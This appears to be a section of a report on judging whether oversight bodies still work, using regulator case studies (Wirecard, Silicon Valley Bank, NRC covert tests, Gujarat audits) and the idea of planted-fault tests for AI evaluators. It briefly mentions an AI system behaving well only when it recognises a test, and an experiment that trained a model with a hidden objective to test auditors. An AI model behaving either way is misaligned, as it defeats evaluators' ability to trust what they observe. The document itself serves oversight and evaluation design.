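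Another option is to check results instead of reasoning. A health regulator can compare an AI system's diagnoses with later biopsies without knowing how the system reached them. Back-checks, in which an independent person repeats a sample of inspections, work the same way. This method is good at finding common errors but poor at finding rare ones, since a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 97% chance of not appearing in a test of 300. It also doesn't help much against a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, unless the overseer can check what the system does in ordinary use.

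An overseer can also stop a system it does not understand. Rost argues that the ability to correct or shut down a system depends more on legal authority and good design than on comprehension, so it is worth investing in now. But somebody still has to recognise when to use that power. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash without fully understanding MCAS, but it waited until three days after the second crash. A regulator that plans to rely on this power should decide beforehand what evidence will trigger its use and who must prove that the system is safe before it can run again.

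## How well the law on paper predicts practice

A regulator can stop a dangerous product only if the law lets it. The statute that sets out its powers is the easiest evidence for an outsider to get, and it is available from the day the regulator opens. How much it reveals depends on how closely practice follows it. Political scientists have measured this mainly for independence, because since the 1990s European governments have set up many regulators meant to be free of ministers' daily control.

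### Scoring independence

Formal independence is the freedom from politicians and industry that a body has in law, and de facto independence is the freedom it has in practice. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 West European countries from 0 to 1 on their formal independence from politicians. The score averages five parts: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board, its obligations to government and parliament, its control over its own money and organisation, and its share of regulatory powers. Each of the first four parts combines several questions about the law. A hypothetical agency head might score as follows:

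| Legal provision | Score |
|---|---|
| Five-year term | 0.60 |
| One minister makes the appointment | 0 |
| Dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 |
| No other government office allowed | 1.00 |
| Term renewable once | 0.50 |
| No legal requirement that the head be independent | 0 |

These average 0.46, and that average would make up a fifth of the agency's total score. The mean for all 106 regulators was 0.41, and the highest score was 0.83. About a fifth of them scored zero because a ministry regulated the sector itself.

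Some of the scoring choices are debatable. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object that earlier indices used arbitrary weights and often treated a law's silence as a lack of protection. They also argue that an agency with few powers can still use them independently, so the breadth of its powers should not count toward its independence score. In their data on 175 regulators worldwide, the way an agency's head is appointed was unrelated to the other signs of formal independence, though many people would check it first.

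De facto independence is harder to score because no single document records it. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, assessed it for 16 West European regulators. The indicators of independence from politicians include how often people move between politics and the agency, how often politicians and the agency are in contact, whether nominations are partisan, and how far politicians influence the agency's budget and rules. The indicators of independence from industry also cover movement of people, contact and influence, along with whether the agency's budget is adequate.

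Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared the two kinds of score for these 16 regulators, counting only independence from politicians. The line that best fits the data is:

de facto independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

The fitted line predicts that a regulator scoring 0.4 on paper will score about 0.47 in practice, and that one scoring 0.7 on paper will score about 0.58. But individual regulators lie far from the line. Its R² is 0.05, so differences in the law account for only about 5% of the variation in practice.

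The slope of 0.37 is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.43 and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.55 to 1.29. That interval includes zero, which would mean that the law makes no difference, and one, which would mean that every gain on paper appears in full in practice. So the comparison doesn't show that statutes are irrelevant. With the same scatter, it would take about 85 regulators for a slope of 0.37 to reach statistical significance. Most of the 16 regulators scored between roughly 0.4 and 0.7 on paper, so they offer little evidence about very weak or very strong statutes.

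Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong protection on paper but much less independence in practice. The Swedish competition authority and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, seemed more independent in practice than on paper. These mismatches support the conclusion if the scores are accurate, but scoring errors could produce some mismatches even if practice followed the law closely.

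### A larger study of agency heads

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied 87 agencies in 17 West European countries. They could include so many because they used a simpler sign of political interference, the departure dates of 321 agency heads. They combined two measures:

- **Turnover** is one divided by the average number of years that heads stay. If they stay five years on average, turnover is 0.2.
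- **Vulnerability** is the share of changes of government that a change of agency head follows within six months.

For example, the Greek financial markets regulator went through five changes of government, and its head changed soon after one of them, so its vulnerability was 0.2. That change came when the government that took office in March 2004 replaced the entire board.

Hanretty and Koop found that, after allowing for differences between countries, agencies with more formal independence were more independent in practice, but they called the effect "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence went with a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation in actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had roughly twice that effect. Going from the weakest statute in the sample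 to the strongest would have closed less than half the gap between the Greek regulator and BaFin, which scored much higher.

Without those allowances, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. That figure is more relevant for an outsider who knows only the statute, and it means the statute is almost useless as a predictor. One likely reason is that governments write stronger protections where agencies need them more. Gilardi found more formal independence in countries with few "veto players", the parties or institutions that must agree to a change of policy. Hanretty and Koop found that agencies in such countries were less independent in practice. Legal protections may therefore help despite the weak correlation, just as heart medicine may work even if people who take it have more heart attacks than people who don't.

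The two studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found a positive slope, but in the smaller study the slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the analysis did not allow for differences between countries. The studies also measured different aspects of independence. Weekly phone calls from a minister would lower an agency's independence on Maggetti's measure, but would affect Hanretty and Koop's only if the agency's head left.

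The larger study has its own weaknesses. An agency head who does whatever ministers want may stay for decades and make the agency look independent. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 heads who had served at least 12 years and thought none of them subservient. For 18 of them, the main evidence was that changes of government had not led to quick changes of head, but a head who did what every government wanted would also have kept the job. Long legal terms may also reduce turnover directly, which would create part of the link between law and practice. When they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government, instead of six, the effect of formal independence fell just short of statistical significance, even at a lenient threshold.

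### BaFin and Wirecard

A regulator can be independent and still do its job badly. Hanretty and Koop found BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, to be far more independent than its Greek counterpart, but BaFin failed to expose the fraud at Wirecard, a payments company that joined Germany's main share index in September 2018. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

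Germany had a two-stage system for checking the accounts of listed companies. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined them first. BaFin could request an examination, but could take one over only in specific cases, such as when it had substantial doubts about the panel's work. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, had experts from other countries review how both bodies had handled Wirecard. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) describes a long series of missed opportunities:

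- **April 2015:** The Financial Times began a series of articles questioning Wirecard's accounting.
- **December 2016:** The panel finished examining the 2014 accounts and found no errors. It did not select the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 in the following two years, and BaFin did not ask it to.
- **February 2019:** After the Financial Times reported forged contracts, BaFin requested an examination. Three days later it banned short selling of Wirecard shares, which is a way of betting that their price will fall.
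- **April 2019:** BaFin filed a criminal complaint against market participants and two journalists on suspicion of market manipulation.
- **May 2020:** BaFin twice concluded that it had no substantial doubts about the panel's examination.

ESMA judged that both bodies had enough staff and that they were highly skilled, so a lack of staff or expertise does not explain these decisions. But information did not reach the people who needed it. BaFin's accounting team was unaware of some relevant press articles, even ones that were followed by sharp drops in Wirecard's share price. Other teams at BaFin knew of a complaint that should have raised doubts about the accounts, but did not pass it on. Confidentiality rules also limited what BaFin and the panel could tell each other.

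The reviewers also had doubts about BaFin's independence. BaFin sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, some before it took action. The reviewers found no evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin, but they had no full record of phone calls between the two. Some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin did not track its employees' shareholdings. None of this would show up in data on how long agency heads stay in office.

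Independence was nonetheless the only guideline on which ESMA rated BaFin below "largely" meeting expectations. The ratings seem generous after such a failure because ESMA took account of BaFin's limited role in the two-stage system, and an agency can do most of what its role requires even when the system as a whole fails.

Outsiders had several years of public warnings about Wirecard, and some evidence about its overseers. ESMA had identified the confidentiality problem in a 2017 review. BaFin's short-selling ban in February 2019 was a public sign that it took the threat from Wirecard's critics seriously, but its request for an examination of the accounts was much less visible.

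Britain's Financial Services Authority is a similar case. Gilardi and Maggetti described it as independent both on paper and in practice, with more than 2,500 employees, yet it failed to prevent the financial crisis. A statistical analysis of national competition authorities, summarised in LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015), found that their independence had no significant effect on inflation or foreign investment. This is a weak test because both outcomes depend on much besides competition policy.

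### Compliance with international standards

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, measures the gap between law and practice more directly. It rates countries separately on technical compliance, which mainly means having the required laws and powers, and on effectiveness, which means getting results. FATF (2022) summarised the ratings of 120 countries and territories. On average, 76% had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but only 10% had effective supervision of banks and other businesses.

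The first of those figures covers all 40 of FATF's recommendations, so the two are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is on rules requiring companies to reveal who really owns them. About 52% of countries had adequate laws on this, and 9% were applying them effectively. Even this gap is partly due to timing, because FATF raised a country's legal rating when its laws improved but left its effectiveness rating as it was at the last full evaluation. Some countries may therefore have had new laws whose results nobody had yet assessed.

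A rating system that rewards new laws can also encourage decoupling, and FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach. It publishes its ratings of laws and of results separately in *Consolidated assessment ratings*, which it updated in May and June 2026. The current round of evaluations puts more weight on results. FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February (FATF, 2026) and on Canada and Türkiye in June.

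### What an assessor can learn from a statute

A statute is better evidence of what a body cannot do than of what it does. In FATF's figures on company ownership, 52% of countries have adequate laws and 9% have effective practice. If every country with effective practice also had adequate laws, learning that a country's laws were adequate would raise the chance that its practice was effective from 9% to about 17% (9 ÷ 52), while learning that they were inadequate would reduce it to zero. A few countries may have effective practice without adequate laws, so the real difference is probably smaller.

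BaFin's legal powers fit this pattern. The regulator had no power to make a company reissue false accounts, and better staff could not have changed that. It could legally take over the panel's examinations, but did not do so for Wirecard before the company collapsed.

Weak legal protection from politicians is a less reliable warning than a missing power, because politicians may choose not to interfere. Hanretty and Koop note that laws in Commonwealth countries often give ministers broad powers over agencies, but that these powers are meant only for unexpected situations. A reader who took such a law literally would overestimate how much ministers interfere. A reader could also underestimate interference, because politicians can change how they treat an agency after the law has passed. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, found that European politicians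 had politicised independent regulators after giving them significant powers.

An assessor can use the statute to list a body's powers, and then ask when the body last used each one. In 2018, for example, it would have been useful to ask how often BaFin had taken over an examination from the panel, and why.

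## Which warning signs are informative

If a regulator such as BaFin has not used a power for years, it may have stopped doing part of its job, or it may have had no reason to use the power. Most warning signs are ambiguous in this way. Daniel Carpenter complained in ProMarket that society had never settled on measurements or red flags for identifying regulatory capture, and much the same is true of the other ways oversight bodies lose capacity. A sign is informative only if it is more common among bodies that have lost capacity than among sound ones, and researchers have seldom measured how often sound bodies show any given sign.

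### Signs at each step of oversight

The table groups ten signs by the step of oversight that each mainly concerns.

| Step | Sign, and what to count | Where an outsider can look | Innocent explanation | Case where outsiders could see it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Workload per inspector: firms, wells or assets for each inspector, over several years | Budget requests, annual reports, records requests | Better targeting or equipment | Offshore drilling, before 2010 |
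| Seeing | Age of the last inspection: the typical gap, and the share of sites never inspected | Published inspection reports | Inspectors deliberately visit low-risk sites less often | England's Care Quality Commission, before 2024 |
| Understanding | Share of work delegated: approvals that the firm's own employees handle, and how many the body rechecks | Auditors' reports, delegation agreements | The firm's engineers know the product best | Boeing 737 MAX, from October 2015 |
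| Understanding | Loss of senior specialists: departures, and the relevant experience of those who remain | Reorganisation notices, staff directories, unions | Retirements for which the body has trained successors | Care Quality Commission, from 2023 |
| Deciding | Acting leaders and vacancies: months without a permanent head, and members compared with the quorum | Appointment records | Slow confirmations, or a capable deputy | WTO Appellate Body, from 2017 |
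| Deciding | Findings overruled: how often managers change their staff's conclusions, and whether they record why | Auditors' reports, staff surveys, lawsuits | Staff are sometimes wrong | None; offshore drilling staff described it after the blowout |
| Acting | No adverse finding for a long time: years since the last penalty, refusal or failed inspection | Enforcement records | Firms are complying | Madoff, but only to people who had complained about him |
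| Acting | Late or stopped publication: delays against the body's own schedule | The body's website and archived copies of it | A new computer system or a redesigned series | No clear case |
| Being heeded | Findings ignored: recommendations with no recorded response | Published studies, compared with later rules | The advice was poor or too costly | Blowout preventer studies, before 2010 |
| Being heeded | Age of unresolved findings: how long they have been open, and how serious they are | Usually confidential, though auditors publish their findings about the body itself | Some repairs take years | None; at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, only supervisors could see it |

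Outsiders can count most of the signs for the first two steps. Signs that managers overrule or ignore findings are more direct evidence of trouble, but the records are usually confidential. One example became public in November 2024, when the GAO reported on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and supervises some banks. Examiners at two banks complained that managers altered their conclusions without consulting them or did not welcome different views, according to RegReport's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024). Some of those managers may have been right. Overruling an examiner and recording the reason is a normal part of a manager's job, so it is more useful to count the decisions with no recorded reason.

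### How much one sign should change a judgement

An invented example shows how to weigh a warning sign. Suppose 20 of 100 oversight bodies are hollowed out, and the sign is present in 80% of hollowed-out bodies and 30% of sound ones. Then 16 hollowed-out bodies and 24 sound ones show the sign. An outsider who sees it should raise their estimate of the probability that a body is hollowed out from 20% to 40% (16 ÷ 40). The sign is informative, but the body is still more likely to be sound.

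Suppose the outsider finds a second sign that is equally informative and independent of the first. About 13 of the 16 hollowed-out bodies and 7 of the 24 sound ones will show it too, which raises the probability that the body is hollowed out to 64%. If the first sign had been absent, the probability would have fallen to about 7%. These results also depend on the starting figure. If only 5% of bodies were hollowed out, the two signs together would raise the probability to just 27%.

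One event can cause several warning signs, so the signs are often not independent. After a budget cut, each inspector has more firms to cover, inspections become less frequent and reports come out late. Suppose that, among bodies that already show the first sign, the second appears in 90% of the hollowed-out ones and 60% of the sound ones. The second sign then raises the probability that a body is hollowed out from 40% to 50%, instead of the 64% it would reach if the signs were independent. If the two signs always appear together, the second adds no information. An outsider therefore learns more from two signs with different causes, such as a rising workload and a series of overruled findings, than from three signs caused by the same budget cut.

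An uncommon sign can be better evidence than a common one. If a sign appears in 20% of hollowed-out bodies but only 2% of sound ones, seeing it raises the probability that a body is hollowed out from 20% to 71%. Its absence is only weak evidence that a body is sound, since most hollowed-out bodies don't show it. Overruling many serious findings without recording any reason may be a sign of this kind, though nobody seems to have measured it.

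### Vacancies and turnover

Leadership vacancies are the warning sign with the best statistical evidence. When a US agency has no Senate-confirmed head, a temporary official usually fills in. That official can keep the agency running but has little reason to start a reform that takes years. In early 2021, for example, an experienced career official was acting head of the Office of Personnel Management, which still processed federal employees' retirement claims by hand. Automating this would have required the cooperation of hundreds of agencies, and she expected to leave the post within months.

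Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, tested whether such vacancies matter, using a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated how well their own agency carried out its mission, from 1 to 5. They averaged the ratings for each of 77 agencies and compared these averages with the number of months each agency had lacked a confirmed head since President Trump took office in January 2017. The average agency had lacked one for 17 of the 42 months.

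After adjusting for other differences between agencies, a 12-month vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. Agencies that lacked a confirmed head for the whole period scored 0.25 to 0.46 points lower. Piper and Lewis summarise this larger gap as about one standard deviation, but that is the top of their range, and the bottom is about half that. The number of leadership changes had no clear effect.

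The study has weaknesses. Only 9% of the executives completed the survey, and they were rating their own agencies. Poor performance might also cause vacancies, if good candidates avoid troubled agencies. The researchers found no statistically reliable link between the skill of an agency's workforce under President Obama and its vacancies under Trump, though the estimate pointed in the direction this explanation would predict.

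In a later study, *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025) addressed the problem of self-rating. They used the same survey but took ratings from executives elsewhere in government, giving most weight to those who worked closely with the agency. Across 125 agencies, a vacancy lasting the whole period was associated with a score about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower. On a scale running from about −2 to 1.4, the fitted curve implies a loss of about 0.3 points after one year and 0.5 after two. It shows little further loss after that, possibly because staff and outsiders eventually start to treat the acting head as permanent. Agencies that had more leaders over the period scored slightly higher, other things being equal. Rapid turnover was therefore not a sign of poor performance in these data, though it may still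 be a sign of political interference, as Hanretty and Koop assumed in Europe.

The two studies share a survey and a presidency, so they don't independently confirm each other. Their estimates also control for many other differences between agencies, so an outsider who knows only the length of a vacancy has much weaker evidence. The simple correlations between vacancy length and performance were −0.17 and −0.11, which means vacancy length accounted for only about 3% and 1% of the variation. If the worst fifth of agencies count as hollowed out and both measures follow a bell curve, then at a correlation of −0.17, learning that an agency's vacancy has been longer than most raises the probability that it is hollowed out from 20% to about 24%. The surveys also covered many agencies that have no oversight role, including one of the highest-rated, which runs national cemeteries.

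Vacancies are also very common. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024) reports that at least 30% of leadership jobs at Cabinet departments lack a confirmed appointee at any given time. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government notes that acting officials generally hurt performance but sometimes contribute needed expertise. A missing agency head is therefore a weak sign of lost capacity, but a missing board member can be a very strong one if the vacancy leaves the board without a quorum.

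### Unresolved findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to take their money out at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023, the day after the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold, customers withdrew about $42 billion. They tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank.

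The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised Silicon Valley Bank jointly with a California regulator. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness, triple the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). Fifteen were more than a year old, and the oldest dated from June 2019, according to a list published by the Federal Reserve. Twelve of the 31 required immediate action, and five of those had been open for more than a year.

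The age of these findings is more informative than their number. A supervisor with no examiners would have no open findings, so a long list partly shows that examiners were working. Some repairs, especially to computer systems, take a long time, but when a demand for immediate action is still open after 33 months, as one of these was, either the supervisors did not mean it or the bank did not take it seriously.

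The subject of the findings also matters. Nearly half concerned computer systems and data security. Only seven concerned the problems that destroyed the bank, which were liquidity (its ability to pay depositors on demand) and interest rates. Daniel Tarullo, a law professor, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that supervisors looked almost exclusively at how the bank managed its liquidity and neglected how little it had. Acting promptly on all 31 findings might therefore not have saved the bank.

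The supervisors were slow to decide as well. They rated the bank "satisfactory" overall and its liquidity "strong" every year from 2018 to 2021. In February 2021 they told its managers that they were pursuing an enforcement action over its computer systems, but then dropped it. That autumn a new team considered lower ratings but delayed them to gather more evidence, partly because their colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Staff later described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. They downgraded the bank in August 2022 and planned a formal agreement requiring it to fix its management, but the agreement was still a draft when the bank failed.

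Surveillance staff at the Federal Reserve had understood the more urgent danger. In June 2022 they warned about banks with large losses on bonds, named this bank among the worst affected and put its parent company on a watch list. Yet in August the examiners wrote that the bank's holdings of cash and bonds offset some of the risk from its rapid growth. By the third quarter of 2022, the bank's unrealised losses exceeded its capital.

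Several other signs would have been falsely reassuring. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the San Francisco supervisors had met the rules on how often to examine the bank throughout the period. Their superiors in Washington had rated their work "Strong" or "Effective" every year since 2019. The number of supervisory hours relative to the bank's size was a useful sign at first. It fell from about 113 hours per $1 billion of assets in 2019 to about 61 in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted examinations. By 2022 supervisors had more than tripled their total hours, which brought the ratio back to about 114. An assessor who looked only at the 2022 ratio would have concluded that the problem was over.

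Across the Federal Reserve System, supervisory staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while bank assets grew by 37%, so staff per dollar of assets fell by about 29%.

Outsiders could not have counted the open findings, because supervisory findings are confidential, but they could see how fast the bank was growing and read what auditors had written about its supervisors. According to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023), the GAO had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider rules requiring them to act on warning signs other than low capital. Twelve years later, the GAO was still concerned about how slowly regulators escalated problems. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reported that supervisors had identified numerous concerns as early as 2018 at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend,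 but had issued no enforcement actions against either. The Federal Reserve agreed to write clearer criteria for escalation, but had not done so by November, when the GAO next reported. Outsiders can therefore often use public audits to measure the age of an auditor's findings about a supervisor.

### When enforcement falls

A drop in violations found is probably the most ambiguous sign. The number an inspectorate finds is the number that exist multiplied by the share it detects. Suppose firms commit 1,000 violations a year and inspectors detect 30% of them, or 300. A fall to 150 the next year could mean that firms halved their violations or that inspectors detected only 15% of the same 1,000.

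A steady total of detected violations can also mislead. If firms notice that inspections have weakened and commit 1,500 violations, inspectors who detect only 20% of them will still find 300.

Data on harm can distinguish between these explanations if they come from neither the overseer nor the firms. For workplace safety, hospital records and insurance claims would work. Injuries per worker should fall along with violations if firms are complying better, but stay level or rise if oversight has weakened. The comparison needs a rate rather than a total, since a recession can reduce total injuries by reducing the number of people at work. It also needs enough time for the harm to appear, and a check that no other change, such as safer machinery, explains the trend.

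This method works well for frequent, visible harms and badly for rare disasters. A bank can take bigger risks for years without any depositor losing money. Tarullo points out that badly made loans may perform well until an economic shock, and cites research finding that examiners become more permissive during economic expansions. Losses and enforcement actions may therefore both be low while the danger is growing. For rare disasters, an assessor has to measure the detection rate directly, by repeating a random sample of inspections or by using covert tests.

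### Hindsight bias

Inquiries usually follow failures, so most of what outsiders know about warning signs comes from bodies that failed. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* summarises an argument by Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese that critics and lawmakers typically turn to regulation first after a disaster. Investigators then read the old files already knowing the outcome, which can make a difficult but reasonable decision look foolish. They rarely examine the files of a similar bank where the same decision turned out well.

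This bias makes it hard to tell how informative a warning sign is. A study of failures might show that 80% of hollowed-out bodies were understaffed, but it can't show how many sound bodies were also understaffed. If 30% of sound bodies were, understaffing raises the probability that a body is hollowed out from 20% to 40%, as in the earlier example. If 70% were, the probability rises only to 22%, and the sign is almost worthless. The figure of 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank is more useful than most because it comes with a comparison to similar banks, but it doesn't show how many banks with just as many findings survived. Signature Bank also had repeated unresolved findings while the FDIC rated it satisfactory, according to JD Supra, but it is a second failure and adds no evidence about banks that survived.

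Researchers can reduce the bias by studying every body in a group, whether or not it failed. Carrigan's comparison of 144 federal agencies did this, using the government's own performance scores for almost all its programmes. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, the average gap between regulators with several jobs and other regulators was 32%. Unlike any number of disaster inquiries, a comparison like this can show that a feature is more common among weak agencies.

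Another method is to record the signs before anyone knows the outcome. An assessor could score 50 inspectorates today, note which ones seem hollowed out and check those predictions five years later. Disasters are too rare to provide a fair test in that time, so the assessor would need a more frequent outcome, such as how many defects independent inspectors found on revisiting sites that each inspectorate had missed.

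### Gaming a published sign

A warning sign can also lose its value once people know that somebody is watching it. For example, under an early set of international rules, banks had to hold capital against promised credit lines that lasted more than a year, but not against shorter ones. Tarullo writes that a high proportion of credit lines soon lasted just under a year, which made them riskier than the short credit lines the regulators had in mind.

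If warning signs are published, oversight bodies and governments could learn to avoid showing them without restoring real capacity. If assessors judge an inspectorate by the age of its last inspections, it can make brief visits to every site. If they judge it by vacancies, the government can appoint a permanent head who does nothing. Carpenter has proposed a published index of capture, partly because officials tend to respond to the criteria by which others review their decisions. That tendency is a good reason to publish an index, but it might also lead officials to satisfy the index without changing much else.

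It seems better to publish the warning signs than to keep them secret, because an honest body needs to know them to correct its weaknesses or dispute a mistaken score. Publishing them allows some gaming that secrecy would prevent, so assessors should rely most on signs that are hard to fake. If an inspectorate hires 20 veteran engineers just to look experienced, it still gains most of what an assessor wanted it to have. Closing an old finding without fixing the problem is easy, so an assessor who relies on the age of findings should also recheck some closed ones.

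The assessor should also group findings by subject. In June 2020 supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to better control who could access its computer systems, and in October 2022 they issued four more findings about access. If they had closed the first finding when they issued the others, the oldest open finding on access would have been five months old when the bank failed, instead of 33.

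## How outsiders can test an overseer

An overseer can game warning signs, so a direct test is often better evidence. The assessor starts with a problem they already know about, or measures one independently, and compares their findings with what the overseer reports.

Outsiders can test an overseer by planting a fault, repeating a sample of its inspections, or measuring the harm themselves. They can also send in experts to review it, but experts who only read documents and hold interviews may never learn whether the overseer catches anything.

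### Planting a fault

The GAO has run several covert tests of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses radioactive materials for hospitals, factories and building sites. Many states license these materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. Congress worries that terrorists could use the materials in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

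In *Nuclear Security*, Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) told a Senate subcommittee how GAO investigators had set up two companies that existed only on paper. In February 2007 the investigators sent almost identical licence applications to the NRC and to one of the states. The NRC mailed them a licence about four weeks later. The investigators altered it to allow larger purchases, and two suppliers offered to sell to them. The state's examiner said she would visit the company before granting a licence, so the investigators, who had no office to show her, withdrew the application.

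This test was especially informative because two overseers received the same application. The results probably differed because the state's policy was to visit every new applicant. The NRC had given examiners 12 screening criteria, including a possible visit, but let them skip the checks if they saw no reason for suspicion. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee later urged the NRC to reconsider its "apparent good-faith presumption" about applicants.

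GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes a later test with three fictitious companies, in which the controls worked in two cases and failed in the third. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators sent forged licences to suppliers, and two American suppliers shipped material. The investigators refused both deliveries, so the material never left the shipper's control. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because somebody recognised the licence as fraudulent. In what appears to be the same case, a foreign supplier asked the state about the licence, and the state spotted the forgery. The supplier stood to lose a sale by asking, and US rules did not require any supplier to ask.

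### What a handful of tests can show

Suppose an overseer catches each planted fault with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all of n faults is (1 − d)ⁿ. An overseer with a 26% detection rate would miss ten out of ten only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). If an overseer catches none of ten, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its detection rate is below about 26%. The same calculation gives these limits for other numbers of faults:

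| Faults planted | Detection rate if it catches none | Detection rate if it catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 78% | Above 22% |
| 10 | Below 26% | Above 74% |
| 30 | Below 10% | Above 90% |
| 60 | Below 5% | Above 95% |

Planting ten faults is enough to expose a very weak overseer, but an overseer that catches all ten could still miss a quarter of similar faults. The results don't show how often it would miss other kinds of fault.

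The GAO's tests were too few to estimate a detection rate. One catch in three attempts, as in 2022, is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%. But the two successful purchases are still strong evidence, because they exposed a gap in the rules that let suppliers of this category of material accept a copy of a licence without checking it with the regulator. A convincing forgery would probably work every time with a supplier that did only what the rules required. The number of tests matters more when the result depends on how alert an inspector is.

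A covert test can also show how an overseer responds to bad news. After the GAO told the NRC the results on 1 June 2007, the NRC suspended its licensing programme, and it issued new guidance on 12 June. In 2022 it agreed that suppliers should verify these licences, but it chose to write a new rule, which would take until at least the end of 2023, rather than issue an immediate order. NRC officials thought the likely consequences too small to justify an order, because the agency counted only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation. The GAO wanted it to count economic damage too, and pointed to a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved a smaller quantity of radioactive material and cost $156 million.

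That is a reasonable disagreement about risk, but in March 2024 the NRC's commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision, so the draft rule failed. As of March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action on it, according to the status page for GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). The commissioners had also split two to two in 2009 on a proposal to track the same category of material. The weak step here seems to be reaching a decision, and anyone can follow that on the GAO's website.

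### Planted faults for AI evaluators

An outsider could test an AI evaluator by giving it models with known flaws. The tester would prepare some models with a particular flaw and some without it, conceal which were which, and ask for the evaluator's usual report on each. The models without the flaw are necessary because an evaluator that called every model dangerous would otherwise get a perfect score.

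Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal parameters or training data, failed. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, but a tester should give an evaluator the same access and time it normally gets. With more of either, the test would measure what the evaluator could do under better conditions.

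The results need careful reading because planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. An evaluator may also be right to report a problem in a supposedly sound model, since the tester knows only about the flaws they planted. Somebody should investigate such reports before counting them as false alarms.

### Repeating a sample of inspections

A back-check needs no planted fault, because the assessor compares an inspector's results with an independent person's repeat of the same inspections.

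The best evidence on back-checks comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. From 1996 the state required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing customers.

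Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half to use it in 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
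2. **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, whatever they reported.
3. **Re-measurement:** staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew this might happen but not when.
4. **Bonuses for accuracy:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

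The researchers also made unannounced back-checks at plants that had stayed in the old system to see how it performed. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

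The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Under the old system, back-checks found about 44% of readings over the limit, while auditors reported about 15%, or roughly a third of the violations. Under the new system, back-checks found about 38% over the limit and auditors reported about 33%, or roughly 86% of the violations. These shares assume that the violations auditors reported were real. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding better auditors.

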